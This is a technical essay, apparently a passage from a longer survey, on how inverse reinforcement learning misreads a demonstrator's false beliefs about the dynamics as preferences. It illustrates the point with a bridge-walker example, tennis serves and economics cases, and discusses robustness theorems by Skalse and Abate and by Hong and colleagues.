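If a tennis server and receiver each vary their play optimally in response to the other, every serve strategy should give the server the same chance of winning the game. Otherwise, the server could do better by switching to a stronger strategy. Anderson and colleagues tested this prediction and rejected it. They then used dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the game, to find the best serve at each score. For most elite servers, this strategy gave a significantly higher chance of winning than the mix of serves they actually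 used. Roger Federer could improve his chances just by changing where he serves at different stages of the game, according to GCER's *Fall 2022 Featured Research Profile* (2022), a Georgetown University summary of the work.

False beliefs about how often each direction wins could explain servers' choices. We can't determine these beliefs from the choices alone, because at each score the choices among three directions give only two independent frequencies, while the server has at least three beliefs, one about each direction's chance of winning the point. If the server believed these chances were the same at every score, each new score would add evidence without adding unknowns.

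The noise scale λ also affects which beliefs can explain a choice. Suppose a single point decides the game, winning is worth 1, and a server choosing between left and right serves left nine times in ten. The log-odds are 2.2, so he must believe that left is better by 2.2λ. With λ = 0.1, that is a difference of 22 percentage points in his chance of winning. With λ = 0.01, it is 2.2 points. With λ = 1, it would have to be 220 points, which is impossible, so no belief can explain his choice.

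He may also want something besides winning this game, such as saving energy for the next set. A learner with the wrong fixed reward will attribute the effects of such motives to his beliefs. Similarly, if the walker has u = 2 and q = 0.5 but the learner assumes u = 4, it will infer q = 0.25 and wrongly conclude that she is pessimistic about the bridge.

Researchers also disagree about how badly professionals play. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) analysed nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates fit the equilibrium theory remarkably closely. Women's win rates fit somewhat less well, and higher-ranked players fit better than lower-ranked ones. Both results could be right, since small errors on individual points might add up over a game. But if the men's play is as good as Gauriot and colleagues find, there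 is much less for false beliefs to explain.

### Recovering the dynamics from competence at many goals

A tester can learn far more by giving an agent many different goals than by watching it pursue a single reward. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at enough goals, a tester can recover the true dynamics of its environment from its policy, up to a bounded error.

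Their environments have finitely many states, at least two actions and dynamics that don't change over time, and some sequence of actions can take the agent from any state to any other. The agent always knows which state it is in and chooses its actions without randomness. Each goal is a sequence of instructions, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if its probability of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

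The proof uses goals that force a choice between two outcomes. Suppose the walker will try to cross the bridge 100 times, and her first action commits her to one of two bets. She wins a prize either if the bridge is open at most r times or if it is open more than r times. She should bet on "more than r" when r is small and on "at most r" when r is large. An optimal walker switches near the median number of openings, so if she switches at about r = 50, the bridge is open about half the time.

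Repeating this for every transition gives an estimate p̂ of each true probability p, with an error of

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.07, and a failure rate of one half raises this limit only to 0.10. For a rare event with p = 0.001, the limit for a perfect agent is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so an agent can be competent without knowing much about unlikely outcomes.

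The goals have to extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent who is optimal only at goals about the next state may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, because it needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to succeed.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

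*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents who randomize, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a higher failure rate could toss a coin to choose between the two tasks every time and reveal nothing about the dynamics. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover the dynamics from agents who don't randomize.

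More surprisingly, the result extends to partial observability, where the agent can't see exactly which state it is in, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually complete the required attempts. It needs to know the probabilities only to choose between the two tasks at the start, and it may achieve a goal without realizing it. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and might fail if the agent loses something by taking longer.

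Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an agent cannot be competent at every goal if its policy is suboptimal and depends only on the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the agent fails more often than that. They therefore test the agent on goals that isolate one transition at a time. If it passes, the error for that transition is at most a term proportional to 1/n plus a term proportional to δ. At n = 100, they report a bound of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the formula of Richens and colleagues.

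Their test requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it is meant for checking an agent rather than discovering the dynamics. In a 625-state maze, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and the agent reliably found both. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops.

### The agent's beliefs and the true dynamics

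The theorem recovers the true dynamics p because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. Inverse reinforcement learning usually needs the agent's believed dynamics b instead.

Suppose the bridge is open half the time, but the walker believes it is open 10% of the time. When offered the two tasks, she switches at about r = 10. A learner who assumes she is competent wrongly concludes that the bridge is open 10% of the time. The learner can detect the error by checking whether she succeeds. At r = 30 she chooses "at most 30 openings", which has less than a one in ten thousand chance of succeeding.

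Richens and colleagues show how to recover her beliefs instead. They assume that she does well by her own model rather than in the real world, meaning that her chance of success, calculated with b, is at least 1 − δ times the best that b allows. The procedure and the error bound stay the same, but the 10% is now an estimate of what she believes. The method works even if she is badly wrong about the bridge, as long as she acts consistently on her beliefs.

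This works because the tester sets the goals and assumes that the walker wants nothing else. If she also wants to get home early, the prize may be worth more to her on some evenings than on others, and the test then has the same problem as Savage's bets.

The alternative is to look for dynamics that make her policy look competent. This can mislead us, because Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does poorly at every goal in some set, we can construct a false model of the world in which the same policy does well at all of them. When the goals concern only which states the agent reaches, a simple model of this kind is one where its actions have no effect, since every policy is then equally good. A soft-optimal walker who believed this would take each route half the time, so we could use her choice frequencies to refute the hypothesis that she believes it, but we couldn't refute it by measuring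 only how often she succeeds relative to the best possible.

Lu and colleagues also find a limit on how precise such a reconstruction can be. The false model must differ from the true one in at least one transition probability by an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the maximum goal depth. A learner that knows only that a policy performs well at goals up to that depth therefore can't guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/n for every transition.

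### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Even an agent with a known reward and accurate beliefs about everything it has experienced can be unpredictable in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI system it calls *grounded*, meaning that the system's internal model correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where we observe it. The system chooses whatever maximizes a utility between 0 and 1. We can observe this utility, but we don't know the internal model.

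In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. The share of patients who do well is 40% under A and 60% under B, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. Now suppose the patients start taking a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at a level that 40% of them already had. Which treatment will the system choose?

Patients who already had that blood pressure and do well make up 20% of all patients under A and 40% under B. The other 60% of patients have never been observed at that level, so the system might expect all of them to do well, or none. Its expected success rate is therefore between 20% and 80% for A, and between 40% and 100% for B. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that agree on everything observed so far. In one, A succeeds 20% of the time after the change and B succeeds 80%. In the other, A succeeds 80% of the time and B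 succeeds 40%. We can't tell which model the system uses, so we can't predict its choice.

They prove a general condition for when an observer can rule out a decision after someone fixes a variable in this way. For the two treatments, the condition holds if the lowest possible success rate of one exceeds the highest possible success rate of the other. The system will then not choose the worse treatment. Otherwise, we can always construct two internal models that fit all the observations but lead to different choices. The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was already common. If 90% of patients had already had the new blood pressure, the range of possible success rates for each treatment would be only 10 percentage points wide.

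Bellot and colleagues also show that an observer can't determine from behaviour alone whether an AI system believes its decisions are fair or harmful. These beliefs depend on what would have happened under a different decision, and models that match on every observed outcome can differ on that.

Observing the agent under many such changes would narrow the possibilities. Levine describes an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt for agents whose utility we know and whose decisions don't alter the conditions that determine that utility. If such an agent knows which change is in force and does nearly as well as possible under every change in a large enough family, then in almost all cases its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility. The model is exact if the agent performs perfectly. In the medical example, the two internal models would then lead to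 different choices once the patients took the second drug.

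## How a false belief is recorded as a preference

Under the correct-beliefs assumption, the learner solves for the reward as if the demonstrator planned with the true dynamics p. If she plans with different dynamics b, her choices reflect her mistake, and the learner can account for it only by adjusting the reward.

### The formula for the misread reward

Let r be her true reward and V her soft value, calculated with her own beliefs b. Her long-run value for an action is

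Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E_b[V(s')]

and her policy depends only on Q. The learner thinks she averages over p, so it needs a reward that gives the same Q under p. We can find one by adding and subtracting γE_p[V(s')]:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ(E_b[V(s')] − E_p[V(s')]) + γ E_p[V(s')]

The last term is what someone with correct beliefs and soft value V would expect from the future. The learner must treat everything before it as immediate reward, which gives

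r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ(E_b[V(s')] − E_p[V(s')])

Q is unchanged, so V and the policy are unchanged too. Other rewards also fit the policy under p, but they all differ from this one by potential shaping.

The difference in brackets is the value she wrongly expects from what follows the action. The learner records it as a liking for the action itself, or as a dislike if she expects too little. A false belief about which of two equally good outcomes will follow has no effect, because V is the same for both. A small error about a disaster can have a large effect. If she overestimates every action in a state by the same amount, her choices in that state don't change, but she will be too keen to reach it, and the learner will infer that she likes the state itself.

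*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulates demonstrators with an "illusion of control", who greatly underestimate how often chance sends them in a direction they didn't choose. If such a demonstrator walks along a cliff, a learner that assumes her beliefs are correct will infer that she likes being near the edge or doesn't much mind falling.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a closely related error in a learner that infers rewards from people's comparisons of short stretches of a robot's behaviour. In their example, a person wants the robot to reach some treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that its grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. Moving left from the left-hand edge therefore looks like a shortcut to her. The learner's model correctly includes a wall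 there, and the learner interprets her choices as if she knew about the wall. It therefore infers a high reward for moving into the wall, and this reward, they write, "conflates goals and beliefs". A robot that maximises it moves into the wall and stays where it is.

One method avoids this error by modelling a person's choice as based on the reward she sees along the way plus her own estimate, possibly wrong, of what the final state is worth. In a simulated five-by-five grid, it recovered the same reward from two people who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. However, the method assumes that people judge outcomes they have been shown, whereas a demonstrator only acts, and her actions may not indicate whether she is getting what she wants.

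### Why a good fit gives no warning

With r̂ and p, the learner calculates the same Q, V and π as the demonstrator does with r and b, so it assigns the right probability to each of her actions. It also assigns the right probability to each next state, because p is the true dynamics.

Nothing else in the record could count against the misread reward, r̂. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) write the log-likelihood of a set of demonstrations, which measures how well a model predicts them, as a sum over actions and transitions plus a term for the starting state. The misread reward scores as high as the true reward combined with the beliefs the demonstrator actually held. This holds for any record from the same environment, including demonstrations set aside for testing, so more of this data only makes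 the learner more certain of r̂.

Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, give an example where the wrong explanation predicts slightly worse than the right one. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. Steinhardt and Evans worry that a small flaw in the correct explanation could make it mispredict more than 1% of her actions, so the system would choose the wrong one. When someone acts on a false belief, the wrong explanation predicts as well as the right one.

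The perfect fit requires letting rewards depend on actions. A learner restricted to state-only rewards or a few features may fit her behavior poorly, but the poor fit wouldn't show whether the cause was her beliefs, the learner's choice of features or its model of the noise in her actions.

### Two misreadings of the bridge walker

Suppose the walker is sure that the bridge is open, and being early is worth 1 to her, so q = 1 and u = 1. She takes the bridge on 73.1% of evenings. In fact, it is open on only 10% of them. The learner has counted the openings and assumes that she knows the figure. To explain her choices, it needs

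c + 0.1·u = 1

where c is the worth to her of taking the bridge for its own sake.

One learner allows for a preference among routes and is given that an early arrival is worth 1 to her. It infers c = 0.9. This equals the error term in the formula, since she expects 1 from the bridge and a well-informed walker with the same wishes would expect 0.1.

Another learner assumes that only outcomes matter, so it sets c = 0 and infers u = 10. In general, such a learner infers a u equal to the true worth of being early multiplied by q/p, where q is the believed chance that the bridge is open and p is the true chance. It can find a u that fits unless the bridge is never open.

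Both reward functions fit her choices exactly and differ only by potential shaping, so the same false belief can look like a fondness for the bridge or a desperate wish to get home.

Suppose each learner's reward guides an assistant. Tonight the assistant can see that the bridge is closed. It can either let her walk there or call a taxi that will certainly get her home early. The table gives each option's net value to her, for a cheap taxi costing 0.5 and an expensive one costing 5.

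| Reward used | Walk to the closed bridge | Taxi costing 0.5 | Taxi costing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her true reward (c = 0, u = 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Taste for routes (c = 0.9, u = 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Outcomes only (c = 0, u = 10) | 0 | 9.5 | 5 |

The assistant that assumes she prefers some routes to others doesn't call even the cheap taxi. It knows that the bridge is closed, but it thinks she goes there for the bridge itself, so it lets her walk to a dead end. The assistant that assumes she cares only about outcomes pays 5 for a taxi that is worth 1 to her.

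Neither assistant has a reason to tell her that the bridge is closed most evenings, because both assume that she knows. Yet telling her may be the most useful thing they could do, since she could then decide about the taxi herself.

The same problem occurs in larger environments. If an assistant plans soft-optimally with r̂ and p, it computes the demonstrator's Q values. It therefore repeats her mistakes, even though it has the correct dynamics and she doesn't.

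Both errors would show if the town repaired the bridge so that it was always open and told everyone. The learner that inferred a taste for routes would then predict log-odds of 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, which means she takes the bridge on 87.0% of evenings. The outcomes-only learner would predict over 99.9%. She would still take it on 73.1% of evenings, because she already thought it was always open.

### Fairness, schooling and hamburgers

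Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates the same error in economics with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to share a sum of money with a responder, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that many people care about fairness.

Suppose the sum is $10. Responders accept an offer of nothing half the time and an even split every time, and the chance of acceptance rises linearly between the two. A selfish proposer who knows this offers $2.50, which responders accept three times in four. She earns about $5.63 on average, compared with $5 from an even split. But a selfish proposer offers $5 if she thinks the chance of acceptance is proportional to the offer and reaches certainty only at the full $10. A researcher who assumed her beliefs were correct would expect a selfish proposer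 to offer $2.50, and so would record her pessimism as a sense of fairness. In Manski's example, four of the six combinations of motive and belief lead to an even split.

A false belief can also hide a preference. In earlier work on schooling, Manski showed that researchers may go wrong if they assume that young people consider their own ability when estimating what education will earn them. If young people ignore it, those who would gain most from college may be no more likely to enrol than the rest. Researchers may then conclude that young people don't care about the returns to schooling, when they do care but estimate them differently than the researchers assumed.

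According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), Aguirregabiria and Magesan studied how McDonald's and Burger King chose their numbers of stores in the United Kingdom, and found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. When they imposed unbiased beliefs, their estimates of how much a rival's stores affect profits were substantially too small. This case is more informative than the invented ones because it shows that assuming unbiased beliefs can change an estimate that economists want for its own sake.

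### Why the assumption became standard

Both fields adopted the correct-beliefs assumption because it leaves only preferences to infer once the learner has estimated the dynamics from observed transitions. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, call it the most common assumption in the literature they review. To explain how much people save, an economist has to know how long they expect to live. Under this assumption, she can take the survival probabilities from demographic data instead of surveying people.

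Economists have kept assuming that people's beliefs are correct even when they drop other parts of rationality. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) studies people who give the present too much weight. It mentions recent work on subjective beliefs but still assumes that these people know the true transition probabilities. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes the same assumption, so it can infer what people expect from the observed transitions and focus on utility and discounting.

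The assumption that beliefs are always correct also helps economists predict the effects of a new policy, because it implies that people's beliefs will match the new dynamics once the policy is in place. Koşar and O'Dea point out that a researcher who allows mistaken beliefs but doesn't model how people form them ends up assuming that these beliefs stay the same under any policy.

Early researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually wanted a machine to copy an expert, so assuming that the expert's beliefs were correct seemed harmless. A reward that reflects her mistakes still reproduces her behaviour perfectly in the same environment. Researchers also assumed that the expert was close to optimal, so they expected few mistakes that mattered. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) shows that standard methods learn incorrect rewards from people with false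 beliefs.

Some newer methods, called *model-free* methods, don't estimate p. They learn the value of the future directly from the next states in the record. Those states come from the true dynamics, so the methods still average over p. Rawat and Rust therefore say that model-free methods implicitly assume rational expectations too.

The error about the dynamics may also be the learner's. Herman and colleagues point out that demonstrations mostly cover states the expert wanted to be in, so they often contain too little information to estimate the dynamics elsewhere. If the learner's estimate is p̂, the formula holds with p̂ in place of p, and the learner records its own error as the demonstrator's preference. Suppose the bridge is open half the time, the walker knows this, and u = 2. If an outcomes-only learner happens to see the bridge open on only one evening in five, it will infer u =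 5.

### When the assumption is reasonable

Beliefs are most likely to be correct when someone has made the same choice many times, sees the result soon afterwards and lives in a stable environment. The walker with q = 1 would soon correct her mistake if she learned from experience. The bridge is closed nine times in ten, so the chance of finding it open on all of her first three attempts is one in a thousand. After a month of evenings, a learner could reasonably assume that the walker knows roughly how often the bridge is open.

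Pessimistic false beliefs can last longer than optimistic ones because they stop people from noticing the mistake. Suppose an optimal walker believes that the bridge is always closed, and the way to it is slightly longer than the road. She never tries it, so she never discovers that it is open. A learner that assumes she knows it is open will infer that she dislikes the bridge or doesn't mind being late.

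Steinhardt and Evans think it is a mistake to treat people as fully informed in most real tasks, though they accept it for narrow ones such as choosing a favourite photo from a display. They describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed could infer that she wanted a walk. They also describe someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. Experience may not correct a false belief in the drug, since a patient who recovers can't see whether she would have recovered without it.

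Many of the decisions that economists study offer even less chance to learn. People usually choose a college course once, and the effect on their earnings takes decades to appear. Manski argues that students face the same problem as economists, who have far more data and still disagree about the returns to schooling. He finds it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that expectations are generally even close to correct, and cites Pesaran's view that the assumption "cannot be maintained outside the tranquility of a long-period steady state".

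Long experience and quick feedback make correct beliefs more likely but don't guarantee them. Reddy and colleagues cite a study in which people's judgments about moving objects were closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's, although everyone has watched things fall and roll since childhood. They also think someone who has practised controlling a robot remotely may still have a settled but wrong idea of how it responds. Even professional tennis players, who learn within seconds who won each point, may misjudge which direction to serve, because a slightly worse direction still wins many points.

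## How large the error in the inferred reward can be

When a demonstrator plans with false beliefs, the reward the learner infers is off by γ(E_b[V(s')] − E_p[V(s')]). This term shrinks to zero as her beliefs approach the truth, but whether a nearly correct belief gives a nearly correct reward depends on how we compare two rewards and on which rewards she might have.

### When two rewards count as the same

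*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) treats a *behavioural model* as a function from rewards to policies. The demonstrator has a true reward r and follows a model g, so her policy is g(r). The learner assumes a model f and infers a reward r̂ with f(r̂) = g(r), which fits her behaviour exactly. If she is mistaken about the dynamics, f and g are the same soft-optimal model, except that f uses the true dynamics p and g uses her beliefs b.

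The learner's model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if, for every r, any r̂ the learner could return is equivalent to r. The definition also requires that the learner get an equivalent reward when f is correct, that f be able to explain every policy g produces, and that f and g differ.

Skalse and Abate use two kinds of equivalence between rewards. The weaker kind requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger kind requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if we can turn one into the other by potential shaping, positive rescaling and *redistribution*. Redistribution applies to rewards that also depend on the next state, r(s,a,s'), and changes the rewards for different next states while keeping each action's average reward the same under given dynamics. For example, if a bridge is open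 half the time, a reward of 2 for finding it open and 0 for finding it closed has the same average as a reward of 1 either way.

Some misspecification does no harm. If the learner assumes a noise scale of 1 and the walker's is really 2, the learner infers that she values the bridge by 1 more than the road when the true difference is 2, but it still ranks the routes correctly. For soft-optimal demonstrators, a wrong noise scale is the only misspecification that always preserves the ranking of policies.

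Skalse and Abate prove that a model is not robust to any error in its transition function, even under the weaker equivalence, if redistribution under that function never changes the policy the model returns. Nearly all sensible models meet this condition, because redistribution doesn't change the expected value of any policy.

This result doesn't distinguish a tiny error in the reward from a complete reversal, because it only classifies two rewards as equivalent or not. Skalse and Abate acknowledged this in 2023 and wrote that if the two dynamics are close, the optimal policies "will presumably be similar". They tested that guess in their next paper.

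### A distance between rewards

The size of the difference between two rewards is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. For example, r and 100r can be far apart but rank all policies the same way, while 0.001r and −0.001r are close together but rank them in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance called STARC, which takes three steps to compute:

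1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it by potential shaping and redistribution, and pick the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Rescale that reward to length 1, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward under which every policy is equally good is 0.5 away from any reward that does distinguish between policies. Two rewards of length 1 at an angle θ are sin(θ/2) apart, so 0.5 also corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly a right angle, but their formula gives 0.71 for that.)

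This distance is used because it tracks the harm from optimising the wrong reward, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. The worst-case harm is small if and only if the distance is small.

Given a distance between rewards, a model is *ε-robust* if every reward the learner could return is within ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two transition functions differ even slightly, the learner's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. They prove the same for a wrong discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next.

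### Why a tiny error is enough

Suppose the walker believes the bridge is open on 50% of evenings, and it is really open on 51%. As before, c is how much she values taking the bridge for its own sake, and u is how much she values being early. For any c and u such that c + 0.5u = 1, she takes the bridge on 73.1% of evenings. The bridge's actual value to her, compared with the road, is c + 0.51u, which equals 1 + 0.01u.

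| Worth of the bridge itself c | Worth of being early u | Worth she expects | Actual worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.02 |
| −99 | 200 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | −200 | 1 | −1 |

The learner sees the same behaviour from all three women and concludes each time that the bridge is worth 1 more than the road. For the third woman this is backwards, and the inferred reward is at distance 1 from hers. Reducing the error in her belief to a tenth of a percentage point doesn't help, because a woman with c = 1,001 and u = −2,000 would be misread in the same way.

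In the general argument, we find a change to the reward that doesn't affect the demonstrator's choices under b but does affect the ranking of policies under p. Adding a large multiple of this change to her reward gives one new demonstrator, and subtracting the same multiple gives another. The two behave identically, but as the multiple grows, their rankings under p approach exact opposites, so the distance between their rewards approaches 1. Any reward the learner returns must be at least half that distance from one of theirs, which gives the 0.5.

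Skalse and Abate change the reward by redistribution, which doesn't affect choices. Redistribution can't alter a reward that depends only on state and action, and they warn that their negative results might not hold for restricted sets of rewards like this. But we can use potential shaping instead. Shaping computed with her beliefs adds γE_b[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) to the reward and doesn't change her choices. It differs from shaping computed with p, which would be harmless under p, by γ(E_b[Φ(s')] − E_p[Φ(s')]), which we can make as large as we like by scaling up Φ. The three women in the table differ in exactly this way, with Φ nonzero only for being home early. The argument fails only if the difference doesn't affect the ranking of policies, for example when no action influences what happens next under either b or p.

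Less extreme rewards are enough if the belief is further from the truth. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate with simpler numbers, an agent moves around a grid and believes that it often slips, so that a move to the right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward gives 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed for movement to the left. Under this belief, both rewards average 1 for choosing right and −1 for choosing left, so the agent behaves the same way under either. If it never slips, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

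We can also compute the distance in the theorem under any dynamics. If these differ from the dynamics the learner assumes, the learner can fail even when the demonstrator's beliefs are correct, because two rewards that look the same under the assumed dynamics can rank policies in opposite orders under the dynamics used for the distance. This part of the result is about moving to a new environment. The part about false beliefs applies when the learner assumes p and we also measure the distance under p.

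### A worst case over rewards

The theorem shows that for every pair of different dynamics and every ε below 0.5, some true reward leads to an error larger than ε. This doesn't imply that most rewards do, or that the walker's does. We can choose that reward after seeing the two dynamics, which is how we arrived at a woman who would give up 200 to avoid being early.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single bad case is enough to violate their definition of robustness. They suggest restricting the rewards to a set that probably contains the true one, though it is difficult to know which set to choose. If the model is ε-robust on a set that contains the true reward with probability 95%, and the learner picks its answer from the same set, the learner's error is at most ε with probability at least 95%.

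Limiting the size of rewards makes the walker much safer. If u is between −2 and 2, an error of one percentage point changes the bridge's worth by at most 0.02, and if someone takes the bridge 73.1% of the time, the learner ranks the routes correctly.

But two rewards can be at distance 1 even when both are small. Suppose c = 0.505 and u = −1. She expects the bridge to be worth 0.005 more than the road, but it is worth 0.005 less. The learner gets her ranking backwards, but she would lose only 0.005 an evening by following the wrong ranking. STARC rescales each reward to length 1, so the distance is the same whether she cares a little or a lot about the difference between the routes.

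The distance can also understate the error. Earlier, the outcomes-only learner inferred u = 10 for a walker whose true u was 1. Both rewards rank the bridge above the road, so the distance between them is 0. But the assistant overpaid for a taxi because it used the inferred reward, and a taxi wasn't one of the walker's options in the environment where we measured the distance. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies after the dynamics change, even if the demonstrator's beliefs were correct.

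### Bounding the loss when rewards are bounded

For a fixed range of rewards, we can bound the harm in the original environment directly from the error term. For each action, we sum the absolute differences between b and p over all next states, and Δ is the largest of these sums. An error of one percentage point about the bridge gives Δ = 0.02, because the probability of one outcome is 0.01 too high and that of the other is 0.01 too low.

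The two averages of V in the error term can differ by at most Δ/2 times the range of V. If every state offers the same number of actions, that range is at most R/(1 − γ), where R is the range of the reward. The misread reward is therefore off by at most γΔR/(2(1 − γ)) at each step. Adding this up over all future steps divides it by another 1 − γ. A planner that optimises the misread reward can overrate its chosen policy by this total and underrate the best policy by as much, so it loses at most

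γΔR/(1 − γ)²

Potential shaping under p doesn't change how the planner ranks policies, so this bound covers any reward that fits her behaviour.

With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.02, the planner loses at most 1.8 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198, which is uninformative because the planner can't lose more than 100. So when the demonstrator looks far ahead, even this more favourable analysis can't guarantee that a belief error of one percentage point is harmless.

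The bound depends on R, so it is compatible with the theorem. The woman with c = 101 and u = −200 has a very large range of rewards, and the woman who loses 0.005 has little to gain or lose.

Viano and colleagues (2021) study a related problem, in which the demonstrator and the learner act under different dynamics, as when a robot learns from the recorded movements of a lighter robot. Skalse and Abate mention that Viano and colleagues also propose an algorithm meant to be more robust to this mismatch. By the same kind of calculation, if one policy runs under two sets of dynamics that differ by Δ, its value changes by at most γΔR/(2(1 − γ)²).

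The two cases produce different records, though. The lighter robot's choices suit its own dynamics, and the states it reaches follow them too. The learner may be trying to match a sequence of states that its own body can't produce, but it can discover this by comparing the recorded transitions with its own. The walker chooses according to her belief b, but the bridge is open or closed according to p, so the recorded transitions look exactly as the learner expects. The bound has the same form in her case, but comparing transitions, the learner's easiest way to notice a mismatch, no longer works.

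### When the error stays in proportion

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan are more optimistic about misspecification in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, such as how much reaching a goal is worth, and the learner picks the parameters that make the recorded actions most likely. They measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. For the error in the learner's model of the demonstrator, they use the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two policies match and grows as one becomes worse at predicting the other's actions.

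Their first result is that even a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any record of continuous actions, any assumed model and any positive amount of divergence, there is a demonstrator whose policy is within that amount of the assumed one in every state, but for whom the squared error is more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are also the ones she was most likely to take, so the error isn't the result of an unlucky sample.

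Suppose a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and her reward favours numbers near 0 if θ is near 0 and numbers near 1 if θ is near 1. Her θ is near 0, but she hugely overrates the numbers in a tiny interval around 1. If the learner sees only her choice of 1, it infers that θ is near 1. The interval can be so narrow that it hardly changes her overall policy.

Such a demonstrator's quirks would have to fall on exactly the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. I agree, and a false belief about the dynamics is especially unlikely to produce this pattern, because it affects her estimate of an action whether or not that action is recorded.

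Their second result gives a condition under which the error stays bounded. The policies must be *strongly log-concave* in θ, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least some positive number κ. Then, on average over records,

squared error in θ ≤ (2/κ) × KL divergence

where the divergence is an average over the states that the demonstrator visits. With unlimited data, the reason is simple. The learner picks the θ that fits best, and the fit gets worse at least as fast as κ/2 times the squared distance from that point. If the true θ were far away, the learner's model would fit badly there. But the divergence measures exactly how badly it fits there, so a small divergence means that the true θ must be close.

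Roughly, log-concavity requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter θ rises, it never becomes attractive again. This is often true, but it fails in a three-by-three grid given by Hong and colleagues, where going up is optimal when θ is at most 4 or at least 6 but not in between.

They also show that for false beliefs, the divergence is at most 2nM·Δ/(1 − γ)², where n is the number of actions and M is the largest size of any reward. The squared error is therefore at most proportional to Δ, the error in the beliefs, but the constant can be very large. In their gridworld, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the constant is 150,000/κ.

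The walker example shows how κ matters. Suppose again that she is sure the bridge is open, it is open on 10% of evenings, and u = 1. The learner that assumes only outcomes matter infers u = 10, so its squared error is 81, although the divergence between her policy and the learner's model of it is only 0.089. If the learner considers values of u from 0 to 10, κ for its model is about 0.002 and the bound is about 91. The theorem holds but permits a very large error, because raising u by 1 changes the log-odds by only 0.1 under the learner's dynamics. When a reward has so little effect on behaviour, a small mistake about behaviour leads to a large one about the reward.

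Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a unique value of θ. This excludes the log-policy reward and potential shaping, and therefore the demonstrators in Skalse and Abate's proof. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real cases, and that rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues treat the lack of a unique answer as a separate question. This is reasonable for a learner that estimates only one or two numbers, but it means that their bound doesn't cover a learner that can choose any reward.

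### Experiments with false dynamics

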